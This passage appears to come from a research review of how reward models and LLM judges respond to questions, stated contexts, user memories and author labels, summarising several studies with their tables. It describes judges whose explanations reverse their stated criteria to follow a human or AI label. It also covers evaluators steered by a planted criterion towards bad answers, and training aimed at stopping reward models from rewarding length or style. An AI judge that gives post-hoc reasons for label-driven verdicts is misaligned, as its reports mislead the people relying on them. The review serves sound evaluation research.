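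In the main experiment, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the researchers checked whether that solution's final answer was right. They then damaged the reward model's input and repeated the selection. With eight solutions per problem, the average accuracy over four datasets was as follows, in per cent.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | RLHFlow outcome | RLHFlow process |
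|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.0 | 65.8 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.2 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Questions shuffled between solutions | 65.2 | 64.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| No selection by a reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Removing the question lowered performance by 0.2 to 3.0 points, which Xu and colleagues regard as minor. They also measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed. Deleting the question changed them least, attaching a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones generally changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on whether a text is coherent, and whether the question and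 solution agree, than on whether the reasoning solves the problem.

Removing the question reduced the accuracy gain from selecting with the RLHFlow outcome model from 10.4 points to 7.4, a loss of nearly a third. The Skywork models had little room to show any effect, because the language model that wrote the solutions they scored was already right 64.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues give no error margins, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

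Xu and colleagues also state that shuffling the questions did the most damage. That is true of the RLHFlow models, which then performed worse than no selection. For both Skywork models, cutting the last half of the solution did slightly more damage. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether all eight candidates for a problem received the same wrong question. If they received different ones, some of the damage came from comparing scores across questions.

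Doing only slightly worse without the question is weak evidence that a model fails to understand problems. Solutions usually restate the facts they need. If one begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5", a reader who never saw the question can still tell that the next line is wrong if it gives 8 as the number left. Even a flawless checker would therefore do fairly well on such solutions. The experiment with random numbers even counts in the models' favour, because a solution that uses the old numbers is wrong for the new question and its score should change. However, Xu and colleagues report only the size of the change, not its direction, and a checker should lower the score of a solution that was correct for the original question.

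### Answers under other people's questions

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) mainly studies how well reward models select training data from many prompts at once, but it includes a detailed test of mismatched questions. Its six core reward models, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings, have 7 to 8 billion parameters and score general helpfulness. The test used the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, each with two human-rated responses.

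The reward models scored each response under its own prompt, four random prompts from the same dataset, and three related prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something else. The *mismatch penalty* is the average drop in score when a wrong prompt replaces the right one, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. The *match accuracy* is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under every wrong one. With four wrong prompts, guessing would give 20%.

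| Reward model | Penalty, random prompts | Match accuracy, random prompts | Penalty, related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA 7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

These models' scores clearly depend on the question. Three open LLM judges, which rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, responded similarly on the older HelpSteer dataset, where their match accuracy with random prompts was 86% to 96%.

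The penalty compares scores across prompts, so c(x) could distort it. If something about the related prompts lowered the score of any answer, the penalty would appear even if the model's scores didn't depend on whether the answer matched the prompt. To check this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply suits all prompts about equally, so if it still scores higher with the original prompt, the difference must come mostly from the prompt itself.

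Against random prompts, the original prompt won 19% to 21% of the time. This had to be close to chance because the original and random prompts come from the same pool. The control is more informative for the related prompts, which have a different author. Chance there is 25%, and five of the seven models tested stayed at that level. DPA chose the original prompt 43% of the time and the Llama-based Skywork model 47%, so part of their penalty for related prompts has nothing to do with the response. With the real responses, the figures were 94% to 97%.

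The penalty for random prompts also depends on formatting. When the researchers left out the marker that ends a response, the penalty shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five core models that use one. An experimenter who formats the input slightly wrongly could therefore conclude that the question hardly affects a reward model's score.

Training on comparisons does not determine the prompt constants, but they turn out to carry useful information. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the highest-scoring 30% of 1,512 HelpSteer responses, drawn from 378 prompts. The selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then estimated each prompt's average score from twelve separately generated responses and subtracted it. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average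 rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because the raw scores had partly reflected that some prompts had better answers than others. The score scale did not transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

### Topic, fit and correctness

The two papers agree where their tests overlap, although they seem to disagree about whether the question matters. Shuffling the questions made Xu and colleagues' RLHFlow models useless for selection, and random prompts sharply lowered the scores in *Poolwise*. A wrong question conflicts with the answer, rather than only withholding information as a missing question does.

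How much removing the question worsens a reward model's scoring depends on the task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and measured how closely the scores followed human ratings among answers to the same original prompt. On HelpSteer, an increase of one standard deviation in human rating corresponded to an increase of 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations in score under the real prompts. Under the fixed instruction, the range fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, and two of the six models tended to give better-rated answers lower scores. All six models also fell on HelpSteer2, but by less. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that part of the drop may come from the unusual input. The smaller effect in maths still makes sense, because a worked solution usually reveals most of its problem, while a recipe for pancakes does not reveal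 whether the user wanted pancakes.

Recognising a wrong topic is also much easier than checking a solution. *Poolwise* shows that mismatches are harder to detect when the wrong prompt is more similar to the right one. When the replacement was a sub-question of the original, the penalty was only 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations and the match accuracy was 69% to 79%. The small penalty is partly reasonable, since an answer to the whole question often answers a part of it. When the replacement was a broader question that included the original, the penalty was about as small, although the match accuracy was at least 90%. None of these tests measures whether a reward model would detect an error within a solution, such as a wrong sign in one line of a proof.

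In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, an earlier benchmark that tests whether reward models can tell a correct response from one that is only on topic. It consists of pairs of instructions with similar wording but different correct responses. A consistent reward model should score each response higher with its own instruction than with the other. Reward models trained in the standard way did far worse than average people. Shen and colleagues also found that policies trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful responses.

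Their design provides the four scores needed to calculate a gap change. When one instruction replaces the other, the gap should move clearly towards the new instruction's response. The poor 2023 results are compatible with the match accuracies near 99% in *Poolwise*, because shared wording removes the clue that makes a random prompt easy to reject. The two studies also tested different reward models on different prompts, so comparing them cannot show whether newer models handle closely worded instructions better.

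### From "best" to "worst"

Reversing a question should also reverse some rankings of its answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol from the model's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma 2. They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

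Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference to the scores, but changing it to "worst" moved words with negative associations up. Christian and colleagues took sentiment values from published word lists and fitted separate lines relating sentiment to score for positive and negative words. Under "best", the line was steeper for positive words than for negative ones in nine of the ten models. Under "worst", the average pattern reversed, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Adding a constant c(x) to every score under one prompt would not change these slopes.

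The ranking as a whole reversed only in part. Christian and colleagues plotted the scores under "best" against those under "worst" and found that some tokens scored well under one question and badly under the other, but a large group scored badly under both. A few scored well under both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. A complete reversal would have been a mistake, because most of the vocabulary doesn't answer either question. A stray piece of computer code, for example, should score badly under both.

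Other parts of s are harder to defend. Christian and colleagues ran an automated search for the short answers that a 2-billion-parameter model scored lowest. The search returned strings containing the word "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. They suspect that harmlessness training caused this, because names of minority groups often appear in rejected answers. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for sentiment, this tendency was statistically significant in two of the ten models under "best" and in eight under "worst".

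The search also found lower top scores for "worst" than for "best". Among two-token answers, "despair" scored 3.4 for "worst", while the top answer for "best" scored 8.2. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where the question calls for it. However, these scores come from different prompts, and a difference in c(x) would produce the same pattern. Longer answers to the "worst" question are better evidence because they share a prompt. The top answers the search found described the matter as debated or impossible to measure and did not name anything bad.

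Christian and colleagues did not formally test framing on answers longer than one word, though reward models normally score much longer ones. Changing "best" to "worst" is also about as blunt as a reversal can be. Prompts that reverse a preference by adding a criterion or describing the user require closer reading.

### Training on answers borrowed from other prompts

Ordinary preference data doesn't directly train a reward model on mismatched questions, because both answers in a comparison were written for the prompt they appear with. The penalties in *Poolwise* must therefore come from pretraining or from generalising smaller differences in relevance. The training method affects their size. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons with two methods, tuning each separately. The average penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations for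 models trained to predict the human ratings and 2.0 for models trained with Bradley-Terry.

A more direct remedy is to add mismatched answers to the data. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) pair each prompt with answers taken from other prompts. They label any answer written for the prompt, even one that human annotators had originally rejected, as better than a borrowed answer, and they label two borrowed answers as a tie. This requires no new human judgements because the labels follow from where the answers came from.

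The main aim is to stop the reward model from rewarding features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or heavy formatting. For a model that scores each answer separately, the three-part split shows how this works. Two answers borrowed from unrelated prompts suit the current prompt about equally badly, so their m terms nearly cancel and the gap g is roughly s(y₁) − s(y₂). The loss for a tie is

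−½ log sigmoid(g) − ½ log sigmoid(−g)

which is smallest when g is 0. Every tie therefore pushes the model to give the two answers the same s. If long answers had been earning an extra point regardless of the question, the ties would pull that point down. The comparisons between a fitting and a borrowed answer push in the same direction, because the borrowed answer is often the longer one and still loses.

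Liu and colleagues tried this with a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, that compares two answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference tests, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also trained one policy with the old reward model and one with the new. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's, the win rate after correction for length was 33.5% for the first policy and 52.5% for the second.

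These figures show that the evaluator is better overall, but they don't measure how much its scores depend on the question. A randomly borrowed answer is usually off topic, and the models in *Poolwise* already reject such answers almost every time. Most of the gain may therefore come from smaller rewards for length and style. Answers borrowed from closely related prompts, like those in Contrast Instructions, would teach finer distinctions, but their labels would be less reliable, because an answer to a related question is sometimes a good answer to this one. The ties also teach the model that a careful, well-written answer to the wrong question is worth no more than a careless one, which could weaken its preference for careful writing when both answers are on topic.

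## Stating a context that should reverse the preference

A fact about the user or the purpose can decide which of two good answers is better, even when the question stays the same. This is more common than a change to the question itself, such as replacing "best" with "worst". For example, a derivation full of equations may suit a physics student but be too hard for a ten-year-old. An evaluator that ranks the two answers the same way for both readers is under-sensitive to context.

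Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, blame such missing facts for much of the disagreement among annotators, who sometimes agree on only about 65% of comparisons. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it should apply under all conceivable circumstances. Most preference labels are not basic, because they depend on what the annotator assumed about the reader, which the dataset does not record.

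### One question, two answers, two contexts

Pitis and colleagues built the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) datasets to test whether evaluators use context. Each item has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and each context favours a different answer. A context is either a criterion, which states in a sentence what matters, or a scenario, which describes the situation behind the question and leaves the evaluator to infer what matters.

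In one item, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales, customers and supply chains. A criterion based on verified nutritional facts and historical data favours A, while one based on the economic impact on the food industry favours B. In the matching scenarios, a high school student is writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business studies competition. Both answers are only one paragraph long, but that fault counts equally against both.

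The correct choice is A for the nutrition class and B for the business competition. An evaluator that ignores the context chooses the same output for both, so it gets one of the two right. Its accuracy over the whole dataset is therefore 50%, however well it judges general quality.

The test is also stricter than checking whether the evaluator reacts at all, because the evaluator passes only if the context changes the score gap by more than the initial lead.

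GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly all of the data. Pitis and colleagues started from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might hold and an answer to suit each. The researchers told it to choose criteria on different matters, such as clarity and accuracy, and to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. They then told it to check its own items and reject doubtful ones, and it wrote scenarios for the roughly 32,000 that passed. After a second round of checks, 10,167 items remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

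Pitis and colleagues judged 100 comparisons of each kind without seeing which answer the dataset favoured, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The check was small and they were judging their own dataset, but it makes widespread labelling errors unlikely. The filtering also made the right choice fairly easy once the context is known, as they acknowledge, so a low score on RPR is more informative than a high one.

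### What the 2024 models did

The table gives accuracy on the RPR test items, in per cent. The judges scored each answer separately, as the reward models did.

| Evaluator | Kind | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | Reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM 7B | Reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral CARM 7B | Reward model fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
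| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | LLM judge | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | LLM judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 50.0–50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

These evaluators are all old now, so the figures are best read as history. Even so, they show that a sentence in the prompt was enough to reverse many rankings by ordinary reward models. Every evaluator that had not trained on RPR scored 10 to 15 points lower on scenarios than on criteria, because scenarios required it to infer what the situation called for. GPT-4 Turbo was further handicapped because it gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke its ties at random.

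The context-aware reward model, CARM, is Mistral RM fine-tuned on about 34,000 comparisons. About 20,000 of these came from RPR, and the rest were general comparisons with bland contexts such as "Overall quality". Fine-tuning reduced the error rate from 13.3% to 1.5% when the context was a criterion and from 25.1% to 3.8% when it was a scenario. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with how GPT-4 Turbo writes contexts, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test items.

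Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built from varied system prompts, is a fairer test. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with context on this benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%. Performance on ordinary comparisons barely changed. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots, agreement with the votes without added context went from 77.6% to 77.2%.

The effect of fine-tuning depended on the training data. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral RM on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection, where every comparison has a criterion but the criterion seldom changes which answer wins. The resulting model scored 64.1% on Multifaceted Bench, lower than before fine-tuning. This may be because using the criterion doesn't help a reward model predict the label if general quality already predicts it.

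### When the criterion conflicts with the default

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested judges on criteria written by annotators. Their benchmark has 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three people labelled each comparison.

The conflict test first has a judge choose an answer without any criterion. If this default choice is also the correct one under the criterion, the case is "invariant"; otherwise it is "shifted". The judge is then given the criterion and chooses again. Accuracy was lower on shifted cases than on invariant ones, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

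Jin and colleagues do not give the accuracies behind these figures, so it is unclear whether they are percentage points or relative drops. If a judge were right in 85% of invariant cases, a drop of 26.32 points would leave 58.7%, while a relative drop of 26.32% would leave 62.6%. "Accuracy drop" usually means points, but their usage elsewhere does not confirm this. They claim a 20% gain for their own reward model over its base model, which roughly fits both a rise of 18.7 points when ties are allowed and a relative rise of 18.5% when they are not.

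Under either interpretation, both judges did worse when they had to abandon their default preference. But some of the drop is probably because those pairs were harder to judge. A default preference may be wrong under the criterion simply because the two outputs are hard to tell apart, and they remain so after the judge reads the criterion. RPR avoids this problem by using the same two answers under both contexts.

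Jin and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model that takes the criterion as a system message, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the criterion as an extra input to each score. The training data combined 248,000 general comparisons with 69,000 for which GPT-4o had written a criterion favouring one of the outputs. On text, the model chose correctly among "first", "second" and "tie" in 75.30% of cases, compared with 54.92% when trained without the 69,000 comparisons. For generated images, the extra data made almost no difference (58.35% with it, 59.14% without). Giving a model the criterion as an input is evidently not enough, and training the model to use it may not help with every kind of output.

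### Evaluators that accept written criteria

When no criteria are stated, reward models that score higher on a general benchmark do little better on questions of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. On subjective everyday preferences with no criteria stated, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

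In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator to judge answers by any written principle, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. The evaluator reads the principle, the prompt and a set of answers, writes out its reasoning, and returns scores and a ranking, so it is closer to an LLM judge than to a scalar reward model. Their benchmark, RABench, contains 1,002 reference rankings under 50 principles. Four language models supplied them, and two people checked each ranking. Yu and colleagues report that existing reward models generalised poorly to new principles.

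RABench does not require reversals, though. For each combination of prompt and principle, ten language models wrote answers intended to follow the principle, so an evaluator that ignored the principle could still beat chance by favouring the more capable models. *DyCoRM* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated images, returns to the stricter design by deliberately keeping pairs of images whose ranking can change with the criterion.

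Another approach, *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), has a language model write criteria for the question and then score the answers against them. These criteria can fit the question, but they cannot reflect a fact about the user that nobody has stated.

Work on LLM judges also suggests that written criteria control verdicts less than they appear to. A rubric may list several criteria without saying which takes priority, so it doesn't determine a winner when each answer meets criteria the other doesn't. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges pick a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where a judge made the same unsupported choice in both answer orders, it chose the answer that met more criteria, although the instructions prohibited choosing on that basis.

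Judges can also react to features of a rubric that should not matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their descriptions, then converted the scores back. Agreement did not improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it often fell by more than the judges' ordinary variation between runs. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it judges at the same time.

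### Stored facts about the user

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A stored fact may be true but irrelevant to the current question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether evaluators can detect when a user wants such facts used.

In the study, 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. For each of their past questions, a language model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories in its input and one without. Participants then compared the two, without being told to favour personalisation. When the model had ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, participants preferred the memory-based answer 38.7% of the time and the one without memories 41.9%, with the rest tied. When it had instructions to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

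The researchers tested evaluators on 291 comparisons in which the participant had a strong preference. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | Agreement with users | Chose the memory-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, memories in the input | 52.9 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, no memories in the input | 58.8 | Less than half |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, memories in the input | 58.1 | 67.2 |
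| Always choosing the answer without memories | 55.0 | 0 |
| The users themselves | – | 45.0 |

The two Skywork rows cover the same answers, so its choices must have changed because the gap between the answers' scores changed. When given the memories, Skywork strongly favoured answers that used them, but this did not help it agree with users. The difference between 58.8% and 52.9% is about 17 comparisons, too few to establish that the memories made agreement worse. The preference for personalised answers is much clearer. The result may not hold for typical questions, because the researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference.

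Their own model matched users' choices in 72.8% of cases. An evaluator compares the two answers on about a dozen features, and a logistic regression fitted to other participants' choices weights those features. Relevant memories and well-supported assumptions count in favour of the memory-based answer, and unwarranted assumptions count against it, but extra headings and greater length have the largest weights. The model still reached 67.0% with the memory features removed, so predicting which style people like accounts for much of its success. There may be little room for improvement, because when ten participants repeated the task three days later, they confirmed their strong preferences only 73.9% of the time.

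*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that adding raw user profiles to the input makes standard reward models less accurate. Its main test therefore omits the profiles and compares an answer that follows the user's personal rubric with one that avoids it. The best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% on one of three subject areas with no information about the user. Human raters had also scored the rubric-following answers higher on general helpfulness, so this figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to the user. If each pair had also been tested with the preference reversed, an evaluator given no profile could not have exceeded chance.

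### The cost of following a stated context

A reward model that follows context well depends on the context being right. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that makes this dependence explicit. Let g(c) be the true gap between two answers in the actual context c, and let ĝ(c) be the reward model's gap when it is told c. If it is told some other context d, its error satisfies

|g(c) − ĝ(d)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(d)|

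The first term on the right is the error the model would make with the correct context. The second is how much its gap changes between the correct context and the one supplied. Training on reversals shrinks the first term by making the gap depend more on the context, but this increases the second term whenever the supplied context is wrong.

Suppose the true gap between the pizza answers is +2 for the nutrition class and −2 for the business competition. A reward model that follows the stated context perfectly has an error of 0 when that context is right and 4 when it is wrong. A model that ignores context and always returns a gap of 0 has an error of 2 in both cases. With these numbers, following the stated context gives a lower average error only if that context is right more than half the time.

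*ProgressCompass* (2026) tests reward models that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. One model's average error fell by 77% when its context gave the true starting point of each subtask, but by only 7% when the starting point came from the model's own earlier estimate. For another model, the reductions were 78% and 70%. The effect of a mistaken context on accuracy therefore varies considerably between models.

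Pitis and colleagues came close to measuring this drawback. They added a criterion to Chatbot Arena comparisons under which poor responses should get higher ratings because the task was to collect bad examples. The table shows the percentage agreement with the original human votes.

| Evaluator | No added criterion | Told to favour bad answers | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM 7B | 77.6 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
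| Mistral CARM 7B | 77.2 | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 77.8 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 39.3 | 28.0 |

They count low agreement as success because the evaluator followed the context. That makes sense if someone really is collecting bad examples. But CARM's fine-tuning data contained only criteria meant to be reasonable, and fine-tuning still made CARM more compliant with this one. If the sentence had entered the prompt by mistake, the same compliance would be a fault.

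The writer of a context can influence which answer CARM prefers. Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a likely criterion for each Chatbot Arena comparison. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the answers, CARM agreed with the human vote 78.1% of the time. When GPT-4 also knew which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. A criterion written to favour the losing answer would presumably shift CARM towards that answer. During policy training, the policy cannot add such a criterion to the prompt, because the prompt is fixed before the policy answers. The risk is that users, developers or memory systems supply a bad one.

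False claims pose a different problem, because an evaluator usually cannot check them. Pitis and colleagues treat the value of an answer as an average over possible contexts, weighted by their probability, and this suggests how much a claim should count. Suppose a user who claims to be a nurse asks about a dangerous drug. A detailed answer beats a cautious one by 1 point if the claim is true and loses by 4 points if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected gap is

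p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

The detailed answer is better only if p is above 0.8, so an evaluator that keeps preferring the cautious answer may be right, even though a test that treats every stated context as true would count that preference as an error.

None of these studies holds the answers fixed and tests whether the same evaluator reverses its ranking when the context is relevant but keeps it when the context is irrelevant or doubtful. The memory study included questions where personal facts helped and others where they did not, but it did not vary the facts' relevance in a controlled way. Demir and colleagues separated prompts where race or gender matters from prompts where it does not, but they compared the reward model's scores for identical answers only on the second group.

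## Labelling a text as written by a human or by an AI

Facts about the user can change which answer is best, but who wrote the answer usually shouldn't matter if the evaluator can read the whole text and the criterion concerns only the text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether the author's identity affects judgments of literary style. They asked people and LLM judges which of two short texts better matched a named style, and varied only the labels that named the authors.

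### Thirty retellings of a bus ride

The human texts come from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in ninety-nine ways. Haverals and Martin took thirty versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and one that avoids the letter "e". For each style, they gave GPT-4 one of Queneau's plainer versions and a one-line instruction, such as to rewrite the story as science fiction. They removed only obvious chatbot phrases from GPT-4's versions.

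Evaluators saw each pair in one of three conditions. The first had no author labels. The second had true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The third swapped these labels. Each of the 556 human participants judged five pairs under a single condition, so nobody could notice the swap. Thirteen language models judged every pair three times under each condition. They included GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since replaced.

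The table shows how often evaluators chose the GPT-4 text, in per cent.

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 LLM judges | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

The last column gives the effect of the labels in percentage points. The two labelled conditions use the same GPT-4 text and the same text by Queneau, but swap their AI and human labels. Compared with the condition without labels, the GPT-4 text lost 19.6 points among the judges when the labels were true and gained 14.7 when they were reversed. Among people, it lost 7.5 points and gained 6.2. Because the experiment labelled either both texts or neither, it cannot separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human one.

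Swapping the labels moved the judges' overall preference by about 1.4 and people's by about 0.6 in log-odds, the scale of a reward model's score gap. A change of 1.4 would turn a 50–50 choice into about 80–20.

All thirteen judge models favoured the text labelled as human, each more strongly than people did on average. Haverals and Martin conclude that the models are 2.5 times as susceptible to the label as people. That ratio is accurate for the choices, but it may exaggerate the difference in how much weight models and people give the label. People differ in taste and attention, and the more their choices vary for such reasons, the less a label of a given weight shifts the percentages.

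The lipogram is the clearest case of error because anyone can check it for the letter "e". Wright's translation has none, while GPT-4's has nine. The AI judges chose the GPT-4 version 28.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 63.9% when they were swapped. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written (18.2%) than when it was labelled as AI-written (38.7%), but each group had just over thirty people, so this difference could be due to chance.

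Swapping the labels had an even larger effect on dialect. The judges chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23.1% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 89.7% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. Swapping the labels made almost no difference for the style called "Hesitation", in which the narrator keeps faltering. No judge chose GPT-4's version when there were no labels, and the judges chose it 10.5% of the time with true labels and 10.3% with false ones. Labels have little effect when one text is clearly better, much as the self-descriptions that Kumar and colleagues added to answers mainly affected close cases.

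### Neutral labels and other AI authors

The original labels differ in more than whether they name a human or an AI. One names a celebrated writer and the other a software product, and one describes its text as "written" while the other also uses "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on the language models with differently worded labels. The figures are again the percentage of choices that went to the GPT-4 text.

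| Labels | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| "written by an award-winning AI" / "written by a human" | 49.5 | 41.0 | 60.6 | 19.6 |
| "AI-authored" / "Human-authored" | 49.7 | 39.6 | 62.7 | 23.1 |
| The same neutral labels, without random sampling | 50.5 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 23.8 |

The effect also appears with neutral labels, so it does not depend on Queneau's name. It was about a third smaller than with the original labels, although Haverals and Martin call the sizes comparable. The neutral-label result, 23 points, is the better estimate of how much the human or AI label matters by itself. They did not test people with neutral labels, so it is unknown whether the AI judges would still be 2.5 times as susceptible as people.

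Nearly all of the reduction came from the condition with true labels, where the GPT-4 text gained about ten points. Under reversed labels it lost only one or two points. If Queneau's name simply added prestige to any text it was attached to, removing it should have had a clear effect in both conditions. Perhaps the judges recognised some of the published translation from their training data, so his name influenced them more when it was attached to his own text. Haverals and Martin did not test this.

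A second study tested whether the result was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models, the original thirteen and GPT-4, each wrote in all thirty styles, and each then judged every model's versions against Queneau's. The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The difference between reversed and true labels was 25.8 points over 17,596 judgements, and it stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one model was left out as judge or as author.

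The effect varied widely across the 196 combinations of judge and author, from −6.7 to +70.0 points. Cohere's Command R was the most susceptible judge, with an average effect of 54.8 points. The study varied only the AI authors and always used the same thirty human texts, by one writer in one translation. The figures may therefore not apply to ordinary human prose, and are even less likely to apply to factual answers.

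### Reasons that change sides

Each judge had to name its choice and then briefly explain it. In the second study, Haverals and Martin had 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with reversed labels.

Some of the explanations contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 treated Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", as a sign of real science fiction under true labels, but called them excessive under reversed labels. Under true labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Queneau's haiku for its sparse imagery and did not mention syllables. Under reversed labels, it chose a poem by the model Mistral Nemo on the grounds that it kept more closely to the pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Queneau's poem follows that pattern, but Mistral Nemo's has four lines and does not.

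To find out how common such reversals are, Haverals and Martin had three other language models code every explanation without seeing the labels. For each of six criteria, the coders recorded whether the explanation used it and which text it favoured. A reversal is when the judge used the same criterion both times but in favour of different texts.

| Criterion | Pairs that used it both times | Reversed |
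|---|---|---|
| Particular words, spellings or sounds | 5,056 | 31.4% |
| Keeping to a formal rule | 1,204 | 30.1% |
| Fit with the genre | 2,854 | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 1,364 | 25.4% |
| Originality | 260 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,057 | 9.0% |

The rates for voice and originality are the least certain, because two people who coded a sample of 98 pairs often disagreed about whether an explanation used these criteria.

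When a judge switched texts after the labels changed, at least one criterion reversed in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when it kept its choice. As Haverals and Martin acknowledge, an explanation written after a choice has to defend that choice, so the table cannot show that the label changed the verdict by changing the judge's criteria. It does show that a sensible-sounding explanation is no evidence that the label had no influence.

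Judges changed which text they chose in 32.5% of pairs. The net shift of 25.8 points implies that the judge chose whichever text had the human label in about 29% of pairs, and whichever had the AI label in about 3%. The label therefore explains most of the changes but probably not all, since the order of the two texts could also vary between conditions.

### People who are told that an AI wrote the text

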